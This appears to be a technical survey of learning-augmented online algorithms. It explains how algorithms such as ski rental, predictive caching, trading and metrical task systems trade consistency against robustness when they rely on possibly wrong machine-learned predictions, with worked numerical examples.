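# Robustness and Consistency When Reinforcement Learning Relies on Untrusted Predictions

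## Untrusted predictions and sequential decisions: the basic terms

Learning-augmented algorithms, or algorithms with predictions, use the output of a machine-learned model without assuming that it is right. This output, called the prediction or advice, may be a number, a suggested action, an estimate of how well each action will turn out in the long run, or a model of how the world reacts. The designer wants the algorithm to perform well when the prediction is good and wants to limit how badly it performs when the prediction is bad. Computer scientists first worked this out for one-off decisions, such as whether to rent or buy skis. Researchers have since tried to extend the idea to control and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and then gets a new observation (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

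CartPole is a standard test problem in which a controller pushes a cart along a track to balance a pole hinged to the cart. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare pre-trained reinforcement learning policies with a linear quadratic regulator, a controller computed from a linear approximation of the physics. The regulator provably brings the system back to rest as long as the true physics stays close enough to the approximation. The learned policies have no such proof. They had lower costs when the pole started near vertical, but at larger starting angles they became less stable and the regulator did better.

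Anyone running such a robot would like the learned policy's performance at small angles and the linear controller's stability at large ones. The linear controller is a baseline policy, a trusted fallback with a proven worst-case guarantee. The learned policy is "untrusted", which means only that nobody has proved anything about it. It may be excellent, or it may perform badly because conditions no longer match its training data. Li and colleagues give the example of an electric-vehicle charging controller trained before the pandemic, whose data no longer fitted once people worked from home.

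### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

In an online problem the input arrives piece by piece, and the algorithm has to commit to each decision before it sees the rest. The usual yardstick is the competitive ratio. Write OPT(I) for the lowest possible cost on input I with full knowledge of I in advance. Then

competitive ratio of A = the largest value, over all inputs I, of E cost(A, I) / OPT(I)

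where E averages over any coin tosses inside the algorithm. A ratio of 2 means that the algorithm never pays more than twice what perfect foresight would have paid, however unlucky the input.

Now add a prediction ŷ of some unknown quantity y*. Its error is η = ℓ(ŷ, y*), where ℓ is a distance that suits the problem, for instance the number of days by which a forecast misses. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field, define three properties in these terms:

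- Consistency c: E cost(A, I, ŷ) ≤ c × OPT(I) for every input I, provided that η = 0.
- Robustness r: E cost(A, I, ŷ) ≤ r × OPT(I) for every input I and every prediction ŷ.
- Smoothness f: E cost(A, I, ŷ) ≤ f(η) × OPT(I) for every I and ŷ, where f never falls as η grows.

Smaller is better throughout, and 1 is perfect. The algorithm acts without access to η, so many designs have a trust parameter λ, set beforehand, that fixes how closely the algorithm follows the prediction. In *Algorithms with Predictions*, Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) write that a practitioner with high confidence in the predictions accepts weaker robustness for better consistency, and a risk-averse one does the reverse. A smaller λ means more trust in Zhao and colleagues' paper but less trust in Li and colleagues'.

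Smoothness alone does not guarantee robustness. The curve f includes a consistency guarantee, f(0), but it includes a robustness guarantee only if it has an upper limit. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) illustrates the difference with a rent-or-buy problem, in which a rule that simply obeys the forecast costs at most OPT + η. The cost rises no faster than the error, but the bound on its ratio to OPT is 1 + η/OPT, which has no upper limit. If the best possible cost is 10 and the error is 990, the bound allows a cost of 1,000. A tighter proof would not remove the problem, because the rule's actual ratio can also grow without limit.

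When searching a sorted list, by contrast, the prediction error is bounded, which makes the algorithm robust without any added safeguard. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii start the search at the predicted position and widen it in growing steps, which takes about 2 log η comparisons, where η is the prediction error. In a list of n entries, η cannot exceed n, so even with a terrible prediction the search takes about 2 log n comparisons, roughly twice as many as ordinary binary search.

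Where there is no such ceiling, an algorithm must be designed specifically for robustness. Choosing at random between the prediction-following rule and a safe one is not enough. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the first rule has an unbounded ratio, so does every mixture that uses it with a fixed positive probability, because even one per cent of an unlimited loss is unlimited.

The meaning of a consistency figure also depends on its benchmark. The definitions above measure consistency against the optimum. *Online Line Aggregation with Deadlines* (2026), which studies how to group requests into shared services, measures consistency against the cost of following the advice and robustness against the optimum. If the advice costs three times the optimum, an algorithm that is 1.2-consistent against the advice can have a cost 3.6 times the optimum and still meet its consistency guarantee.

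### States, actions and Q-values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. In the common discounted version, a factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the next step's cost relative to this one's, so a policy's total cost from a starting state is

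J(π) = E (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

where cₜ is the cost at step t. Many papers use rewards and maximise them, which only flips the sign. Others count a fixed number of steps T and leave out the discount.

The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (the smallest Q*(s′, a′) over actions a′)

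In words, the long-run cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the discounted cost of acting optimally from whatever state follows. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally without planning, by taking the action with the smallest Q-value in each state. Every finite discounted MDP has a single policy that is optimal from every state, a textbook result restated in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023).

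Take a delivery robot with two states, steady and wobbling, and γ = 0.9. Nothing here is random.

| State | Action | Immediate cost | Next state | Q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Slow | 2 | Steady | 20 |
| Steady | Fast | 1 | Wobbling | 21.7 |
| Wobbling | Recover | 5 | Steady | 23 |
| Wobbling | Carry on | 4 | Wobbling | 24.7 |

We can find the last column by hand by guessing that the best policy goes slow when steady and recovers when wobbling. Going slow forever has a cost of V = 2 + 0.9V, so V = 20. Recovering has a cost of 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23. Using these values, the cost of going fast is 1 + 0.9 × 23 = 21.7, and the cost of carrying on is 4 + 0.9 × 23 = 24.7. Each is 1.7 higher than the cost of the guessed action in the same state, so the Bellman equation holds in both states and the guess was right. In both states, the action with the lower immediate cost has the higher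 total cost.

The regret of a single policy π is J(π) − J*, its cost minus the cost of the optimal policy. In work on learning over repeated episodes, such as *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), regret is the sum of these gaps across episodes, so a learner keeps it low by improving quickly. A single policy's regret can be converted to a competitive ratio using J(π)/J* = 1 + regret/J*.

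### How a wrong prediction outlives its step

Suppose the robot does not know Q*. Instead, it gets a predicted table Q̃ from a learned model and always takes the action with the smallest predicted cost. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of advice grey-box because the value estimates are visible, whereas black-box advice consists only of the suggested action.

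Suppose the prediction is right except that it puts the cost of fast at 19.9, which is 1.8 too low. The robot now goes fast whenever it is steady, and then recovers. Its total cost from the steady state solves V = 1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81V, which gives about 28.9 and a regret of 8.9. Now suppose the prediction also puts the cost of carry on at 22.9, again 1.8 too low. The robot goes fast once and then wobbles for ever, at a cost of 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 and a regret of 17. Each wrong choice would add only 1.7 to the cost if the robot acted optimally afterwards, but with both errors it chooses wrongly at every step. The discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the regret is 10 × 1.7 = 17.

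However, the size of an error is a poor guide to its harm. If the prediction for fast had been 100, it would have been off by 78.3, but the regret would have been zero because the robot would still have gone slow. The harm depends on whether the error changes the robot's choice and how often the robot returns to the state where that happens.

In this example the mistakes add up at a constant rate, but mistakes can also compound. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, 2025) studied a learner that copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. Small copying errors carry the learner off the expert's course, and the gap between the two courses can grow much larger than the original errors. When actions are discrete, earlier theory limits this amplification to a polynomial in the number of steps. For continuous actions, Simchowitz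 and colleagues prove that it can be exponential, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves, as long as the expert and the learner's policy are both smooth and deterministic. In their simulation of one such system, sending zero or random control inputs produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because those errors did not build up.

That system was built to be hard, and the same paper offers two remedies. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the error, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. The theorem also concerns imitated actions rather than predicted Q-values, so it does not transfer directly. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a guarantee proved for a finite table will hold for a robot arm.

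Blending two policies is also riskier in sequential problems than in one-off decisions. In a one-off decision, choosing randomly between two options has an expected cost equal to the weighted average of their costs. For control, Li and colleagues prove that averaging the actions of two stabilising controllers can produce an unstable one, so a fallback that is proven stable on its own does not make the blend safe. For example, suppose the state is a pair of numbers (p, q) and the target is (0, 0). One controller makes the next state (4q, 0) and the other makes it (0, 4p). Either one alone reaches the target within two steps from any state. From (1, 1), the first goes to (4, 0) and then to (0, 0). In a linear system, averaging their actions at every step also averages the next states, which gives (2q, 2p). From (1, 1), the system then goes to (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8) and so on without limit.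 The general theorem applies to systems with at least two state variables and as many independent controls. For any fixed mixing weight strictly between 0 and 1 and nearly any first linear controller, some stabilising second controller makes the blend unstable.

### Average cost, worst case and safety at every step

A policy can do well on average over typical conditions and still have a terrible worst case, as CartPole's learned policies do. Consistency and robustness are worst-case guarantees, but in an MDP the worst case is taken over environments and predictions, while chance within a run is averaged out. Li and colleagues (2023) define both using the ratio of expected costs, J(π)/J*. An algorithm is k-consistent if this ratio is at most k in every MDP of the class when the value estimates have no error, and l-robust if it is at most l whatever the error. Suppose the optimal cost is 20,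 and a policy costs 20 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. Its expected cost is 29.8 and its ratio is 1.49, so a robustness guarantee of 1.5 would allow this policy despite the run that costs 1,000.

Safety at every step is a separate requirement that no single step cross a limit, whatever the total comes to. A policy can be proven stable and still not meet it. *Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary learned policy with a fallback that eventually reaches a target region with probability at least 1 − ε. The algorithm uses the learned policy at step t with a probability that shrinks fast enough as t grows for the probabilities to have a finite sum. The learned policy therefore acts only finitely many times, after which the fallback acts alone, so the combination keeps the guarantee of eventually reaching the target. However, if the probability at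 step t is at most 0.99 to the power t, the learned policy may still act for up to 100 steps on average, and the basic theorem doesn't limit how far the system strays in that time.

Malaniya and colleagues prove such a limit in a second theorem, which requires further conditions. One is that the learned policy must never enter a state whose estimated value is lower than the starting state's. The distance from the target then stays under a fixed bound at all times, again with probability at least 1 − ε. However, the system's dynamics and the value estimate determine that bound, and it could easily be wider than the corridor the robot drives in. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, aimed at the stricter standard and optimised a policy for a simulated pendulum without the pendulum ever falling down. The difference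 matters most where a mistake cannot be undone. Without the recover action in the two-state example, a single fast step is 17 worse than a slow one, instead of 1.7.

This raises three questions. How much robustness must an algorithm give up for a given gain in consistency, and can a better algorithm avoid the tradeoff? Does the answer also apply to agents with wrong value estimates, whose mistakes determine which states they face next? And how much of it still holds when the states and actions are continuous or too many to list, so that nobody can check the predicted Q-values one by one?

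## Ski rental and the first exact tradeoff, 2018 to 2020

Two papers from 2018 began the work on how much robustness an algorithm must give up for better consistency. *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) studied computer caches, and Kumar and colleagues studied ski rental, the rent-or-buy problem from the previous section. The exact tradeoff for ski rental is now known, with a curve of achievable guarantees and a proof that no algorithm does better. The caching work came first, and it shows how much damage a few wrong forecasts can do when each decision affects later ones.

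### Caching with a forecast of the next request

A cache is a small, fast memory with room for k items. When a requested item is not in the cache, the system has a miss. It must fetch the item from slow memory and, if the cache is full, evict another. The aim is to minimise misses. An algorithm that knows all future requests does this by evicting the item whose next request is furthest away. Without that knowledge, the competitive ratio of any deterministic algorithm grows at least in proportion to k, while that of the best randomised algorithms grows like log k.

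In Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's version, each request comes with a forecast of when the same item will next be requested. The obvious algorithm evicts the item forecast to return last, and they show that it can fail badly. Suppose a cache holds two of three items, a, b and c. Each round has 101 requests, one for a and then 50 each for b and c, alternating, and the rounds repeat forever. The best policy misses twice per round, once to load a and once to reload the item that a replaced. Now suppose two forecasts in each round are wrong. One places the next request for a two steps away instead of 101, and one forecast for b is off by two steps. Because a always seems due next, the algorithm never evicts it. Items b and c then keep replacing each other in the other slot, and the algorithm misses 100 times per round instead of twice, although the average forecast error is only one step per request.

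A natural fix is to evict any item whose predicted time has passed without a request. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii construct another sequence on which this rule also fails, because its competitive ratio again grows in proportion to the error.

Their own algorithm, Predictive Marker, builds on an older randomised algorithm called Marker. Marker marks each item when it is requested, and on a miss it evicts a random unmarked item. When every item in the cache is marked and another miss occurs, it erases all marks and starts a new phase. Predictive Marker instead begins by evicting the unmarked item predicted to be requested furthest in the future. If that item is requested again within the same phase, the forecast was misleading, and the algorithm has to evict another item. That item may return too, creating a chain of evictions. After about H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k evictions in a chain, roughly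 log k, the algorithm stops using forecasts for that chain and evicts at random.

With η as the total forecast error, the competitive ratio is at most

2 × min(1 + 2√(5η/OPT), 2H_k)

The square root comes from the order in which items return. In a chain of m wrong evictions, the items return in the reverse of the forecast order. Reversing the order of m items requires a total error of at least m²/5, so an error of η allows at most √(5η) wrong evictions. For a cache of 100 items, the bound is 2 when the forecasts are perfect and never more than about 20.7. Marker without forecasts has a ratio of about 9.4, so the guaranteed ratio under bad forecasts is roughly twice the ratio without forecasts. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (2025) gives the bound with different constants, which keep the same upper limit but make the bound 4 at zero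 error.

The terminology was not yet standard. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii use "robust" for a ratio that worsens gradually with the error, now called smoothness, and "competitive" for the guarantee that holds under any forecast. Kumar and colleagues gave robustness its present meaning, and Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues credit them with the definitions in *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020), which extended the caching work to other problems where changing course has a cost.

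### The ski rental rule

A skier does not know x, the number of days the season will last. Renting costs 1 a day, and buying costs B once. The lowest possible cost in hindsight is OPT = min(x, B). Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule is to rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B, which never costs more than twice the optimum. The best randomised rule has an expected cost of at most about 1.58 times the optimum.

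Now the skier gets a forecast y of the season's length. Simply obeying it has no worst-case limit, as the previous section explained. Kumar and colleagues use the forecast only to move the purchase day. Their trust parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and here a smaller λ means more trust:

- If y ≥ B, buy at the start of day ⌈λB⌉.
- If y < B, buy at the start of day ⌈B/λ⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. A forecast of a long season brings the purchase forward, and a forecast of a short one delays it.

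For consistency, suppose the forecast is right. If it is short, the season ends before day B and the skier only rents, which is optimal. If it is long, the optimal cost is B. The skier rents for ⌈λB⌉ − 1 days, which is fewer than λB, and then pays B to buy. The total is less than (1 + λ)B, so the rule is (1 + λ)-consistent.

For robustness, let t be the purchase day. If the season reaches day t, the total cost is t − 1 + B, however long the season lasts. The optimal cost never falls as the season gets longer, so the worst of these seasons ends on day t.

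- After a long forecast, t = ⌈λB⌉ and the optimum for that season is t. The ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/t, which is less than 1 + 1/λ because t is at least λB.
- After a short forecast, t = ⌈B/λ⌉ and the optimum is B. The cost is less than B/λ + B, so the ratio is again less than 1 + 1/λ.

If the season ends before day t, the skier pays only rent, and the ratio is even lower. The rule is therefore (1 + 1/λ)-robust.

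Take B = 100 and λ = 0.5. After a long forecast the skier buys on day 50. If the forecast was right, the cost is 49 + 100 = 149 against an optimum of 100. If the season ends on day 50, the cost is still 149, but the optimum is 50. After a short forecast the skier buys on day 200, and in a season that reaches that day the cost is 299 against 100. Other values of λ give the following ratios for B = 100:

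| λ | Purchase day after a long forecast | Ratio if that forecast is right | Ratio if the season ends on that day | Purchase day after a short forecast | Ratio if the season reaches that day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 100 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 | 200 | 2.99 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 1.24 | 4.96 | 400 | 4.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.09 | 10.9 | 1,000 | 10.99 |

As λ shrinks, each further gain in consistency requires a larger loss of robustness. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the competitive ratio by 0.5 when the forecast is right and raises the worst-case ratio by about 1. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.1 reduces the first ratio by only 0.15 and raises the second by about 6.

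Kumar and colleagues also prove a bound that grows with the forecast's error. The ratio is at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)OPT), where η is the error in days. With λ = 0.5 and an optimal cost (OPT) of 100, each day of error adds at most 0.02 to the bound.

They tested the rule in simulations with B = 100, season lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 400 days, and forecasts with random noise. At λ = 0.5, the deterministic rule had a lower average ratio than the best forecast-free randomised rule until the standard deviation of the noise reached about 200 days. The set-up contributed to this impressive result, because about three-quarters of the seasons last at least 100 days and the forecast only has to place the season on the correct side of 100.

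The skier must choose λ once, before the season starts, while a controller that makes a series of decisions can adjust λ as it observes the prediction errors.

### Why no rule does better

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, proved that for large B any deterministic rule with consistency 1 + λ has robustness of at least 1 + 1/λ. Kumar and colleagues' rule therefore achieves the best possible tradeoff for a deterministic rule. Wei and Zhang note that two earlier papers also contain the result.

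Let B = 100 and suppose the forecast is 1,000 days. Each morning of the season, the skier has the same information whether the season will end that day or last 1,000 days, so a deterministic rule amounts to choosing a purchase day t in advance. Suppose the skier wants a consistency of 1.5. If the forecast is right, the optimal cost is 100, so the skier may spend at most 150. Renting throughout would cost 1,000, so the skier has to buy, and t − 1 + 100 ≤ 150 means buying by day 51. If the season instead ends on the purchase day, a skier who bought on day 51 has paid 150 in total for a season that would have cost 51 to rent, a ratio of 2.94. Buying earlier makes this ratio worse.

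For general B, the same steps give a robustness of at least 1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1), which approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. The conflict comes entirely from the days the two seasons share. To achieve good consistency, an algorithm must buy skis during those days, before any evidence could show that the forecast is wrong. A more sophisticated algorithm could not avoid this conflict, because it would have the same information.

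Randomising the purchase day does help, provided that the season's length does not depend on the skier's coin tosses. Wei and Zhang show that any algorithm with robustness γ has a consistency of at least

γ × ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1))

A sketch for large B shows where the formula comes from. If time and money are both measured in units of B, buying costs 1 and renting costs 1 per unit of time. Suppose P(x) is the probability that the skier has bought by time x, and p(x) is its derivative. As the season length x increases, the expected cost rises at the rate p(x) + 1 − P(x), where p(x) is the rate of buying and 1 − P(x) is the chance of still paying rent. Robustness γ means that the expected cost of a season of length x ≤ 1 is at most γx. A skier who expects a long season should buy as early as this limit allows, which keeps the expected cost at exactly γx until the skier is certain to have bought.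 This gives p(x) = γ − 1 + P(x), whose solution is P(x) = (γ − 1)(eˣ − 1). P(x) reaches 1 at time k = ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)), so the expected cost stays at γk for any longer season. The optimal cost for a long season is 1, so the ratio of expected to optimal cost is also γk.

Wei and Zhang's proof uses a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of buying on each day. Consistency gives one linear inequality, and robustness gives one for each possible season length. All of these inequalities involve the probabilities for the first days, so consistency and robustness still conflict, though less than in the deterministic case. With a robustness of 3, the best consistency is 1.22, compared with 1.5 for a deterministic algorithm. With B = 100, the skier chooses a purchase day at random from the first 40, with later days slightly more likely.

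Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule reaches this limit for large B. The robustness bound in their 2018 conference version was slightly too small. The corrected bound is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/B, an increase of one per cent when B = 100.

Some of the other tradeoffs from 2018 were avoidable. Kumar and colleagues also studied how to schedule jobs of unknown length on one machine to minimise the sum of their finishing times. Their algorithm gives a fixed share of the machine to the job with the shortest forecast and divides the rest equally. For two jobs and a consistency of 7/6, its robustness guarantee is 5.33. Wei and Zhang instead run both jobs at equal speed for as long as the consistency target permits, then finish the job with the shorter forecast first. This has a robustness of 1.5, which they prove is the best possible at that consistency. A tradeoff published without a lower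 bound may therefore reflect only the algorithm analysed. With n jobs, any algorithm that is optimal under perfect forecasts has a robustness of at least n.

### Failure at a tiny error

An algorithm with the best possible pair of consistency and robustness guarantees can still perform terribly when the forecast is off by a fraction of a per cent, because neither guarantee limits how quickly performance worsens as the error grows from zero. Researchers call such algorithms brittle. Zhao and colleagues point to examples in one-way trading, where a trader exchanges a fixed amount bit by bit as prices change, without knowing future prices. Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, likewise warn that looking only at consistency and robustness can hide this brittleness.

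The problem is easiest to see in a simpler version called one-max search, in which the trader sells everything at once. Suppose prices always lie between 1 and 100, and the trader gets a forecast of the highest price. One rule is to wait for that price and, if it never comes, sell at the final price. This is optimal when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 100 and the price peaks at 99.9 before falling to 1, the trader sells for 1. An error of 0.1 has raised the ratio of the highest price to the sale price from 1 to 99.9, almost the worst that these prices allow. No rule with perfect consistency has a better worst case, because a trader following any such rule must turn down 99.9 when the forecast is 100.

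This objection is serious because real forecasts are almost never exactly right, but it applies to some algorithms more than others. The ski rental rule and Predictive Marker have bounds that grow gradually as the error rises from zero, so a small error does little harm to either.

One remedy for brittleness is to design algorithms for smoothness. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) describes two examples. Elenter and colleagues let the user specify how performance may decline as the error grows, and build a trading algorithm that meets that specification. Benomar and colleagues treat smoothness as a third goal in one-max search and find algorithms that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Li, Christianson and Li also define ε-consistency, a guarantee that holds for every error up to a chosen size ε. In the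 trading example, selling at 95 when the forecast is 100 gives a ratio of at most 1.06 for any peak between 95 and 100. But this simple rule only moves the sudden drop in performance to peaks just below 95, since a peak of 94.9 can still end in a sale at 1. The user therefore needs some idea of how large the errors usually are.

A forecaster could state how uncertain its prediction is. *Optimal Algorithms for Ski Rental with Soft Machine-Learned Predictions* (2019) uses a forecast of the probability that the season lasts at most B days, and the algorithm uses that probability to choose a random purchase day. Sun and colleagues, whose work Li, Christianson and Li also describe, use forecasts with a stated uncertainty and balance performance when that uncertainty is accurate against performance in the worst case. The worst case still matters because the stated uncertainty is itself a prediction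 and can be wrong.

### Designing for each forecast

The worst-case curve hides another weakness of the 2018 ski rental rule, because it uses one consistency figure and one robustness figure for all forecasts, and the hardest forecasts determine both. Li, Christianson and Li therefore define consistency and robustness separately for each forecast value y. They call an algorithm strongly optimal if it is on the best overall curve and, for each y, no other algorithm improves one of the two figures without worsening the other. They prove that the 2018 rule is not strongly optimal.

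An example shows the slack in the 2018 rule. Let B = 100 and λ = 0.5, and suppose the forecast is 60 days. Under the rule, the skier plans to buy on day 200. If the forecast is right, the skier rents for 60 days and the ratio is 1. If the season goes on past day 200, the ratio is 2.99. Planning to buy on day 100 would also give a ratio of 1 when the forecast is right, but the worst ratio would be only 1.99, so waiting until day 200 improves neither ratio.

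The rule also performs worse than necessary when the forecast is just above B. With a forecast of 120 days, it buys on day 50, giving a consistency of 1.49 and a robustness of 2.98. A skier who planned to buy on day 121 would pay 120 if the forecast was right and at most 220 otherwise, so the ratios would be 1.2 and 2.2. For a forecast of 1,000 days, no such change improves both ratios, and Wei and Zhang's argument applies in full.

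Li, Christianson and Li find strongly optimal algorithms by solving two optimisation problems in turn. For the forecast received, they first find the best consistency that keeps robustness within a target, and then the best robustness among the decisions with that consistency. They measure the gain by multiplying the consistency and robustness ratios. For deterministic ski rental, this product falls by a factor of up to (1 + 1/λ)/2, which is 1.5 at λ = 0.5 and 5.5 at λ = 0.1. The maximum applies to the most favourable forecast, so it does not estimate the typical gain. They also report improvements for most ranges of forecasts on records of computer power management and on trading of a stock-market volatility index.

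### When tossing a coin is the best one can do

Ski rental needs careful design because choosing at random whether to obey or ignore the forecast is not robust there, but random choice works well in caching. In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) modify an ordinary algorithm so that, at each request, it follows the advice with probability τ and otherwise acts as usual. Applied to Marker, this gives a consistency of at most 2/τ and a robustness of at most 2H_k/(1 − τ). With 100 items and τ = 0.5, the consistency bound is 4 and the robustness bound is about 20.7, the same as Predictive Marker's worst-case bound. Random choice is safe here because the algorithm follows only advice that Marker might have chosen at random. It never evicts a marked item, which limits the harm that bad advice can do.

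In some problems, a coin flip is also optimal but still gives a poor result. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, study a player who sees a series of random values and may keep only one. The player knows the probability distribution of each value but has to accept or reject it before seeing the next. Guarantees here are fractions of the expected reward of a "prophet" who always picks the largest value, so larger is better. Without predictions, the best possible guarantee is 1/2.

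If the player also gets a prediction of every value, and these predictions may be wrong in any way, consistency C and robustness R satisfy

C + R ≤ 1

The proof needs only two items. The first is always worth 1. The second is worth 1/ε with a small probability ε and otherwise nothing, so it is also worth 1 on average. The prophet gets 2 − ε on average. The player's policy comes down to two numbers: the probability p of taking the first item when the prediction for the second is zero, and the probability q of waiting when that prediction is 1/ε. With correct predictions, the expected reward is

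p + q + ε(1 − p − q)

If the predictions are always reversed, the expected reward is exactly 2 minus this amount, so the two rewards add up to 2 whatever the player does. Dividing each reward by the prophet's reward of 2 − ε gives two guarantees whose sum approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

Choosing randomly between two rules reaches this limit. With probability w, the player picks the item with the highest prediction, and otherwise uses the classical rule that guarantees 1/2. This gives a consistency of C = w + (1 − w)/2 and a robustness of R = (1 − w)/2, which add up to 1. At w = 0.5, consistency is 0.75 and robustness is 0.25. Raising w increases consistency and reduces robustness by the same amount, and no other way of using the predictions gives a better tradeoff in the worst case.

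The difference from ski rental probably arises because a skier can rent for another day at a small cost and see whether the season continues. The player in the two-item example has to decide about the first item before learning anything about the second, and so cannot test the prediction before committing.

Brüstle and colleagues get past the limit, but only by restricting the errors. If the player gets a single prediction of the largest value, and it is never too high, the player can accept the first value that reaches both the prediction and a suitable minimum. Because the prediction never exceeds the largest value, it can never cause the player to reject everything. This rule still guarantees 1/2 when the prediction is too low to be useful, and it guarantees 3/4 when the prediction is exact, for a sum of 1.25. Brüstle and colleagues prove that no algorithm that keeps the 1/2 can guarantee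 more than 3/4 with an exact prediction. For this improvement, the player must know that the prediction is never too high, or that it is too high by at most a known factor, in which case the player can scale it down first.

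## Problems where changing course is costly, 2020 to 2023

Buying skis ends the ski rental problem, but in most sequential problems an algorithm that followed bad advice has to make its next decision from a bad position. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers worked out how this changes the tradeoff between robustness and consistency when an algorithm can leave a bad position but is penalized for the distance it moves.

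### Metrical task systems and convex function chasing

A metrical task system has a set of states and a distance, dist, between any two of them. In round t the algorithm sees a cost function fₜ, which gives the cost of being in each state during that round. It then chooses a state xₜ and pays

fₜ(xₜ) + dist(xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The first term is the service cost and the second is the movement cost. In caching, for example, the state is the content of the cache, the movement cost is 1 for each item replaced, and the service cost is infinite if the cache lacks the requested item. For the general problem with n states, the best deterministic competitive ratio is 2n − 1.

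In convex function chasing, the states are points with d coordinates and every fₜ is convex, so the cost at a point between two others never exceeds the weighted average of their costs. An operator deciding how many servers to run in several data centres faces this kind of problem, because a bad allocation is expensive and so is changing it. The best known algorithm has a ratio of d + 1, and with ordinary Euclidean distance every algorithm's ratio grows at least like √d. Worst-case guarantees are therefore weak in high dimensions, where good advice can help a lot.

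Two papers described below measure consistency against the cost of following the advice and robustness against the optimal cost. If an algorithm's cost is never more than r times that of a trusted algorithm with competitive ratio C, the algorithm is rC-robust. A smaller trust parameter ε means more trust.

### Switching between the advice and a trusted algorithm

In *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*, Antoniadis and colleagues use a predicted state pₜ for each round. Earlier caching work predicted when an item would next be requested, which is not enough for general problems. When items have different loading costs, even perfect forecasts of this kind leave a ratio that grows like log k for a cache of k items. The error η is the total distance between the predicted states and the states of some good solution computed in hindsight, whose cost is denoted OFF.

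A predicted state can be close to a good one and still be very expensive, so the first step is to correct the prediction. The algorithm moves to the state x with the smallest

fₜ(x) + 2 dist(x, pₜ)

which is the cost of a detour from the predicted state to x and back. The total cost is then at most OFF + 4η. To see why, take the hindsight solution and replace its states oₜ by the algorithm's states xₜ, one at a time. Each replacement adds at most 2 dist(oₜ, xₜ) + fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(oₜ). By the triangle inequality, this is at most

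2 dist(oₜ, pₜ) + [2 dist(pₜ, xₜ) + fₜ(xₜ)] − fₜ(oₜ)

Since xₜ minimises the bracket, the bracket is at most 2 dist(pₜ, oₜ) + fₜ(oₜ). The service costs cancel and leave 4 dist(oₜ, pₜ), which sums to 4η over all t.

This bound can grow without limit, so the second step adds a trusted algorithm. The combined algorithm simulates both the advice and the trusted algorithm, and always occupies the current state of one of them. It follows the advice until the advice's total cost reaches 1, then the trusted algorithm until its total cost reaches 2, then the advice again until its total reaches 4, and so on, doubling the limit at each switch.

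In an example on a line, the starting position is 0. Before round 5, the only allowed positions in round t are t and −t. From round 5 onwards, they are 5 and −t. The trusted algorithm always goes left, while the advice goes right and stops at 5.

| Rounds | Followed | Budget | Positions | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Advice | 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Trusted | 2 | 1 → −2 | 3 |
| 3–4 | Advice | 4 | −2 → 3 → 4 | 6 |
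| 5–8 | Trusted | 8 | 4 → −5 → … → −8 | 12 |
| 9 | Advice | 16 | −8 → 5 | 13 |

The combined algorithm has a total cost of 35, compared with 5 for the advice and 9 for the trusted algorithm. Most of the 35 came from crossing between the two sides. The combined algorithm's cost is 7 times that of the advice, and this ratio approaches 9 in longer versions of the example.

It cannot exceed 9 once the first few budgets are spent. Both algorithms started from the same place, so the distance between them is at most the sum of their costs so far. Each earlier budget therefore counts at most twice, once for following an algorithm and once for leaving it. If the current budget is 2ᵐ, the earlier ones add up to less than 2ᵐ, and the total is less than 2 × 2ᵐ plus the current algorithm's cost. That algorithm had already exceeded its previous budget of 2ᵐ⁻², so the first part is at most 8 times its cost,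 which makes 9 in all. If the other algorithm is the cheaper one, the ratio is lower. Antoniadis and colleagues thus obtain a competitive ratio of

9 × min(C, 1 + 4η/OFF)

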